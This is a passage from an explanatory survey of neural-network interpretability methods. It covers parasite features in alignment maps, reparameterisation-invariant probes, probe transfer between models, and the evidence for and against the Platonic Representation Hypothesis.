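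This part of the reply answers the theorem, but it means that a high intervention score is not enough. Researchers also need to predict behaviour that they did not use to train the map. Vafa and colleagues' tests of how networks learn new tasks from a few examples are one way to do this, since they measure what a network does after further training.

A perfect score may not be desirable. Suppose a network follows the two-step algorithm but always treats one pair of different objects as matching. An algorithm that includes this error would fit the network better than the correct algorithm. But if we adopted it, we could no longer say that the network misrepresents the pair. To say that, we have to prefer the correct algorithm, which is simpler but fits slightly less well.

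### When a linear map joins two unrelated directions

Many researchers allow only linear maps, which rules out the lookup table in the 2025 theorem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can still produce false successes.

Their main example is a rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are", as in "The woman next to the counter are". A competent language model doesn't follow this rule, but its activations may well contain one direction that separates men from women and another that affects whether the next verb is singular or plural.

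A simplified version with two numbers shows how a map can connect them. Let g be −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and suppose the model prints "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. Both subjects are singular, so the model starts with n = −1 for each. Now take the linear map

φ(g, n) = (g, n − g), with the inverse φ⁻¹(u, v) = (u, u + v)

and swap the first coordinate between runs.

| | Base activation (g, n) | After φ | After the swap | After φ⁻¹ | Verb |
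|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Woman" swapped into "man" | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | are |
| "Man" swapped into "woman" | (1, −1) | (1, −2) | (−1, −2) | (−1, −3) | is |

Both swaps give the verb that the false rule predicts, so the rule would get a perfect score on a test that swapped only between men and women. Yet gender has no effect on the verb in the model itself. Without a swap, or with a swap between two sentences about women, the model still prints "is". The swaps connect gender to the verb because they change g while holding the second new coordinate, n − g, fixed, so n has to change by the same amount as g.

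Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can always produce one if a direction cleanly separates two groups of inputs, another direction controls the output, and the inputs within each group are similar enough that swaps between them don't change the output by accident. A rotation can also produce one, but under stricter conditions, because it can't stretch distances. In the example above, the best rotation would raise n only from −1 to 0, too little to change the verb. If g were −3 for men and 3 for women, a rotation could raise n to 2.

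The paper's experiments used a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates, trained to make the verb depend on gender, which is a false rule. In Pythia-1B, this worked considerably better than a rotation alone. In Qwen2-1.5B, at the best layer for each method, swaps shifted the odds towards the false rule's verb by a factor of about 17, compared with about 8 for a rotation alone. In GPT-2 Medium, the factor was about 12 for both methods. The paper leaves open whether the rotations had found parasite features there, but the result gives little reason to treat rotations as safe.

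This case is unlikely to mislead anyone, because nobody would seriously propose that gender controls the number of a verb. Addition is more worrying, because the proposed algorithm is one that people learn at school. In 27 + 64 = 91, the units add up to 11, so we carry one to the tens. In 18 + 11 = 29, we carry nothing. If a model stores the carry as a variable, replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should change 91 to 81.

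Earlier researchers using rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B. With the slightly more flexible map, Sutter and colleagues made the swaps work. They then removed the two dimensions the map had found. The model still got 98.8% of two-digit sums right, compared with 99.1% with nothing removed, so it hardly needed those dimensions to add.

The researchers also trained new maps to change the sum by some other amount whenever the carry differed. For every amount from 1 to 9, the swaps worked at least 96.6% of the time. A real carry changes the tens digit by one, and it would be very odd if the same variable also added 7. More likely, the prompts differ along one direction, other directions affect the printed number, and training can connect the first to whichever of the others the researchers choose.

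Models sometimes compensate for a part that researchers remove, so the small loss of accuracy isn't decisive by itself. The results for the other amounts make the case much stronger, but Llama might still store a carry variable in a nonlinear format.

Researchers can look for parasite features by checking where the activations lie before any swap. Sutter and colleagues did this for the real rule that "key" takes "is" and "keys" takes "are". They found that ordinary prompts with singular subjects already lay in the region where the model favours singular verbs, and those with plural subjects in the plural region. For the false gender rule, the two groups of prompts were clearly separate, but the difference between them was at right angles to the direction that changed the verb.

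The paper suggests that a probe could have a similar problem if the direction it finds happens to affect some unrelated output. This is less likely when the output is complicated and the researchers did not train the probe on it. The Othello probes learned only to read the board, but when researchers edited the activations along the probes' directions, the network's full set of predicted legal moves changed to match the altered board almost perfectly. An accidental link between two directions could easily change "is" to "are", but it would be very unlikely to produce the right moves on many different altered boards.

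## What stays the same when two networks encode things differently

Researchers can use alignment maps to change a network's coordinates to suit an algorithm, but the network's own coordinates are also partly arbitrary. If a layer passes its activation straight to a table of weights, an engineer could double the activation's first number and halve every weight that applies to it without changing the network's outputs. This is a reparameterisation, a reversible change of internal coordinates that leaves the outputs the same.

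Reparameterising a network changes its format but gives us no reason to think that it now represents something different. A claim about what the network represents should therefore hold before and after the change. If the claim holds in only one set of coordinates, it is at least partly about format.

### Two networks with identical outputs

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, asked how much two networks can differ inside if their outputs are identical. They start with the output layer, where the score for a token is u · h, the token's vector times the final activation. Suppose a second network has its own activations, h*, and its own token vectors, u*, but gives every token the same score for every input. Lee and Kondor prove that a single table of numbers, G, then converts one network's activations into the other's:

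h* = G h

The same G works for every input, and the conversion also works in reverse.

To prove this when each activation has two numbers, we pick two tokens, such as "August" and "May". Their scores are weighted sums of the numbers in h. Because the networks agree, the same scores are also weighted sums of the numbers in h*. That gives two equations with two unknowns, so we can solve for h*. If U is the table of the first network's two token vectors and V is the second's, then V h* = U h, so h* = V⁻¹U h, and G is V⁻¹U. With 768 numbers per activation, we need 768 tokens.

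Both networks' activations must have the same number of dimensions. The token vectors must also point in enough different directions for the equations to have a single solution, and the activations must cover every dimension. If some direction had no effect on any score, the networks could differ along it in any way. A version of the theorem covers networks that agree only on probabilities, which stay the same if every score rises by the same amount. If the output layer adds an offset to each score, the activations can also differ by a shift, giving the affine map h* = G h + c.

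In practice, no two separately trained models have identical outputs, so Lee and Kondor also prove that similar scores imply similar activations, after a linear conversion, unless the output layer responds only weakly to some direction. If the output layer's weights shrink a direction by a factor of ten, the activations can differ ten times as much as the scores.

The theorem covers only the last layer. Nonlinear steps separate earlier layers from the output, and Lee and Kondor acknowledge that activations in those layers may not match up so simply between networks. Much of the evidence about months and places comes from these earlier layers.

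### Probes that survive the change

Suppose a linear probe with weights w predicts some property from h. A probe with weights wG⁻¹ makes exactly the same predictions on the second network, because wG⁻¹h* = wh. Researchers who use linear probes should therefore agree about what is decodable, whichever network they study.

Researchers probing two networks may reach different conclusions if they let a probe use only a few of an activation's numbers, since one network might keep a property in a single number and the other might spread it over hundreds. Lee and Kondor showed a similar effect with artificial activations and a target that depended on products of numbers. They changed the coordinates at random 20 times. After they converted a probe that used every square and product to the new coordinates, it gave the same predictions to at least ten decimal places. A probe limited to the 50 terms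 that had mattered most in the old coordinates did far worse than guessing the average, with an R² of −18.3.

Lee and Kondor also work out which families of probes are both small and stable. A family is small if it consists of all weighted sums of some finite list of continuous functions. It is stable if an affine change of coordinates never takes a probe outside the family. They prove that any such family, apart from the one containing only the zero function, must be the set of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes with an offset are the polynomials of degree up to one. Degree two adds squares and products, which is enough for the two-bit problem that linear probes cannot solve. The polynomial x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match.

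This is a good argument for linear probes, but neural-network probes with ten hidden units are also stable, because their first layer can compensate for any affine change. The theorem excludes them only because the sum of two such probes may need twenty hidden units, so the family doesn't meet this definition of small. Stability alone therefore can't settle the debate about large and small probes.

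A set of probes responds to only part of an activation, which Lee and Kondor call the "probe-visible" part. Two linear probes, for latitude and longitude, respond to at most two directions out of 768 and can't detect changes along the rest. Lee and Kondor prove that if the linear probes on two networks can produce the same set of predictions, a linear transformation matches the networks' probe-visible parts exactly, even when their activations differ in size. Two networks could therefore share a map of the world even if the rest of their activations have little in common.

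To test this on language models, researchers trained 11 probes for toxicity and similar properties on Qwen-2.5-7B. They then used unlabelled text to match the visible parts of Qwen and Mistral-7B, and applied the probes to Mistral. The toxicity probe scored 0.98 on Qwen and 0.93 on Mistral, where guessing would score 0.5. The probe for attempts to get round a model's safeguards fell from 0.97 on Qwen to 0.67 on Mistral. On a network with random weights, the two probes scored 0.58 and 0.52.

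The second network may still encode a property even when a probe for it transfers poorly. In another test, a probe for privacy violations scored 0.68 on Mistral when Lee and Kondor matched only the parts of the activations used by eight probes for other properties, and 0.93 when they matched the whole activations. The information was available in Mistral, but mostly outside the parts those eight probes used.

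### From a circle to an ellipse

A two-dimensional example shows what a reparameterisation can do to the ring of months. Suppose the final activations for the months lie on a circle of radius 1, with December at (1, 0), March at (0, 1), June at (−1, 0) and September at (0, −1). Now multiply the first number of every activation by 5, and divide the first number of every token's vector by 5. The scores don't change, because

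(u₁/5)(5h₁) + u₂h₂ = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂

But the months now lie on an ellipse that is five times as long as it is wide.

| | Circle | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from December to June | 2 | 10 |
| Distance from March to September | 2 | 2 |
| Angle between December and February, seen from the centre | 60° | 19° |
| Nearest month to March | February and April (equally near) | September |
| Order around the loop | calendar order | calendar order |
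| Can a linear probe recover the original positions? | yes | yes |

The two networks give the same probabilities for every next word, but someone who looked only at nearest neighbours would conclude that the second one confuses spring with autumn.

If a reversible linear map converts one network's representations into another's, a linear probe can decode the same information from both. The months still form a closed loop, and historical years still form an open curve because a reversible linear map cannot join a curve's two ends. Equal steps also stay equal, so if the step from "man" to "woman" matches the step from "king" to "queen" in one network, it does in the other.

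Claims about distances and angles may not hold when the encoding changes. Examples are Gupta and colleagues' measurements of the angles between weekdays, and the use of angles to decide whether two sparse autoencoders have found the same feature. Stretching can also change which directions principal component analysis picks out. Engels and colleagues' test for a two-dimensional feature depends partly on coordinates too, because it tries to split the feature using only rotations and shifts. If latitude and longitude were independent, the test would count them as two simple features. But if a reparameterisation slanted their axes, a rotation could no longer separate them, and the test would count them as one irreducible feature. The ring of months, however, still counts as irreducible when stretched into an ellipse.

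Distances can still be informative. A trained network has a particular set of coordinates, and some of its steps depend on them. ReLU, for example, acts on each coordinate separately, so mixing the coordinates first would usually change the result. Comparisons within one network are also safer. David and Fomin's largest model had the same coordinates whether or not the prompt scrambled the calendar, so an arbitrary choice of coordinates can't explain why the distances between the months changed.

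### Do separately trained networks converge?

A network's outputs don't determine the distances between its representations of different examples, so two networks that agree on those distances must have something in common besides their outputs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) argued that such agreement is growing. In it, Huh, Cheung and colleagues surveyed earlier reports of convergence and found that these distances become more similar between image and language models as the models get larger. They conjecture that networks trained only on images and networks trained only on text will converge on similar representations of the world that the images and text depict.

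Their main evidence used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each pair, they found the ten pictures nearest to the picture in an image model's activations and the ten captions nearest to the caption in a language model's. The score is the proportion of neighbours the two lists share. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives a score of 0.135 for DINOv2, an image network trained without text, and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, when chance would give about 0.01. Better language models tended to score higher.

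Another common measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For each network, a researcher subtracts the average activation and takes the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs, which gives a table of similarities. CKA compares the two networks' tables on a scale from 0 to 1. Rotating the activations or enlarging them all equally doesn't change the score, but stretching one axis does. CKA between the circle of months and the ellipse is only 0.73. Another measure compares each month's two nearest neighbours, and the circle and the ellipse share only 14 of those 24 neighbours. A low score on either measure is therefore weak evidence that two networks represent different things.

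Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by measuring how well a linear map converts each network's activations into the other's. To test whether two networks solve a task in the same way, they make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task, then check whether a network resembles its own variants more than it resembles the other network. On sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, pairs within the GPT-2 and Pythia families scored 0.73 and 0.92 on average, where 1 means the test can't distinguish the two networks. Pairs from different families scored 0.13, which fits earlier evidence that the two families use different mechanisms. But linear maps can make networks look too similar. When the activations have more dimensions than there are examples, a linear map can usually match two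 unrelated sets of activations perfectly, so researchers need to test it on new examples.

CKA can also be too high. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that it rises with the number of dimensions even when two networks have nothing in common. On 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks that each spread their activations evenly over 100 directions get a CKA of about 0.1 by chance, and about 0.5 if they use 500 directions. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deeper networks because there are more pairs to choose from.

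Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions many times, finding the best match each time, and measuring how far the real score exceeded nearly all the shuffled ones. With this correction, the correlation between CKA and language model quality fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which things are near one another, but not on the distances between them.

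*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that the agreement is not just local. For each network, it joined all the inputs into a tree with the shortest possible total length, and it found that the trees of image and language models increasingly shared links. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so this is largely the same evidence. The first paper's result about distances is more informative. It gave less credit for a shared neighbour if the two networks put it at different distances. When a 10% difference reduced the credit to 0.39, the average score fell to 39% of its original value. Under a rule ten times as strict, the score fell to about 6%, and the advantage of larger models shrank.

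The correction for chance can create or remove a trend. When Shi and colleagues applied it to the best match between layers, the correlation between CKA and model size went from 0.68 to −0.85 in the first LLaMA family but hardly changed in the Pythia family. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families they tested, so Gröger and colleagues' results don't rule out convergence in CKA. Measures of shared neighbours can also be sensitive to such choices. In the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, their correlation with model size went from 0.84 to −0.92 when Shi and colleagues left out a step that clips extreme activation values.

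Koepke and colleagues tested how detailed the agreement is by increasing the collection from 1,024 pictures to 15 million. The score for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest match for a picture of a car may be the only other car, but in a large one the image model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Having more pictures to choose from does not fully explain the fall, because pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. The score for image and language models stayed stable when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours instead of the nearest ten.

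The original evidence compared each item's ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024, or about 1% of the set, so it was about broad categories. Short captions leave out much of what a picture shows, which could explain the lack of finer agreement. Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words, but agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. Image and language models then reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement between two image models, by one measure that compares the order of all the distances. Recent language models also didn't continue the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

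### What could make networks agree

Even the coarse agreement could come from the similarity measure, since unrelated networks can have high CKA, or from the examples used for the comparison. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that the models alone can't fully explain the agreement, because an activation depends on both the network and its input. Researchers could check how much the examples contribute by comparing features that involve no learning, such as counts of the words in each caption and the colours in each picture. If these already shared many neighbours, the agreement between trained networks would be less remarkable.

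Networks can also agree because they have the same fixed biases. Shi and colleagues isolated such an effect in linear networks that compress and rebuild data. Without a penalty on large weights, no pair of runs agreed on distances, either among the 48 pairs at each sample size or among 500 pairs with unlimited data. With the penalty, pairs agreed reliably once they had 4,096 examples. The data had the same source in every case, so the training method made the difference. We would expect this if the outputs don't determine the coordinates, because something else then has to. The effect was weaker in networks that classify images, which agreed on nearest neighbours even without the penalty when trained on 250,000 images.

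*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence that networks trained to model the same environment converge, but that their architecture limits how far they converge.

The influence of the world is hardest to separate from that of the data. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, so a network trained on photographs and one trained on text may share the interests of the people who made both. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) notes that Huh and colleagues, in their mathematical argument, treat each kind of data as a one-to-one view of the same events. If so, the same things would occur together in pictures and in text. But pictures and text don't match one to one, since the caption "a dog on a beach" fits thousands of photographs, and no photograph shows that a dog is *not* on a beach.

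Researchers could separate these causes by using numbered cities, whose positions models would have to learn from statements about distance. Each row of the table describes a different change to this setup.

| Possible cause | What to do | Sign that it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity measure | Compare each city in one network with a random city in the other | The score is still high |
| Design and training | Train two networks of the same design on unrelated maps | Both encode position in the same unusual format |
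| Shared data | Put the same false distances in both networks' text | Both misplace the same cities |
| Shared world | Train different designs on different true statements about one map | They agree on distances that neither text states |

The last experiment would be the best evidence for Huh and colleagues' conjecture, especially if the agreed distances were correct, but it wouldn't justify every conclusion people draw from convergence. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. It proposes the more modest reading that networks learn similar statistical models of whatever structure produces their observations. On that reading, the networks could recover the structure behind their text just as well if the cities and the map were invented.
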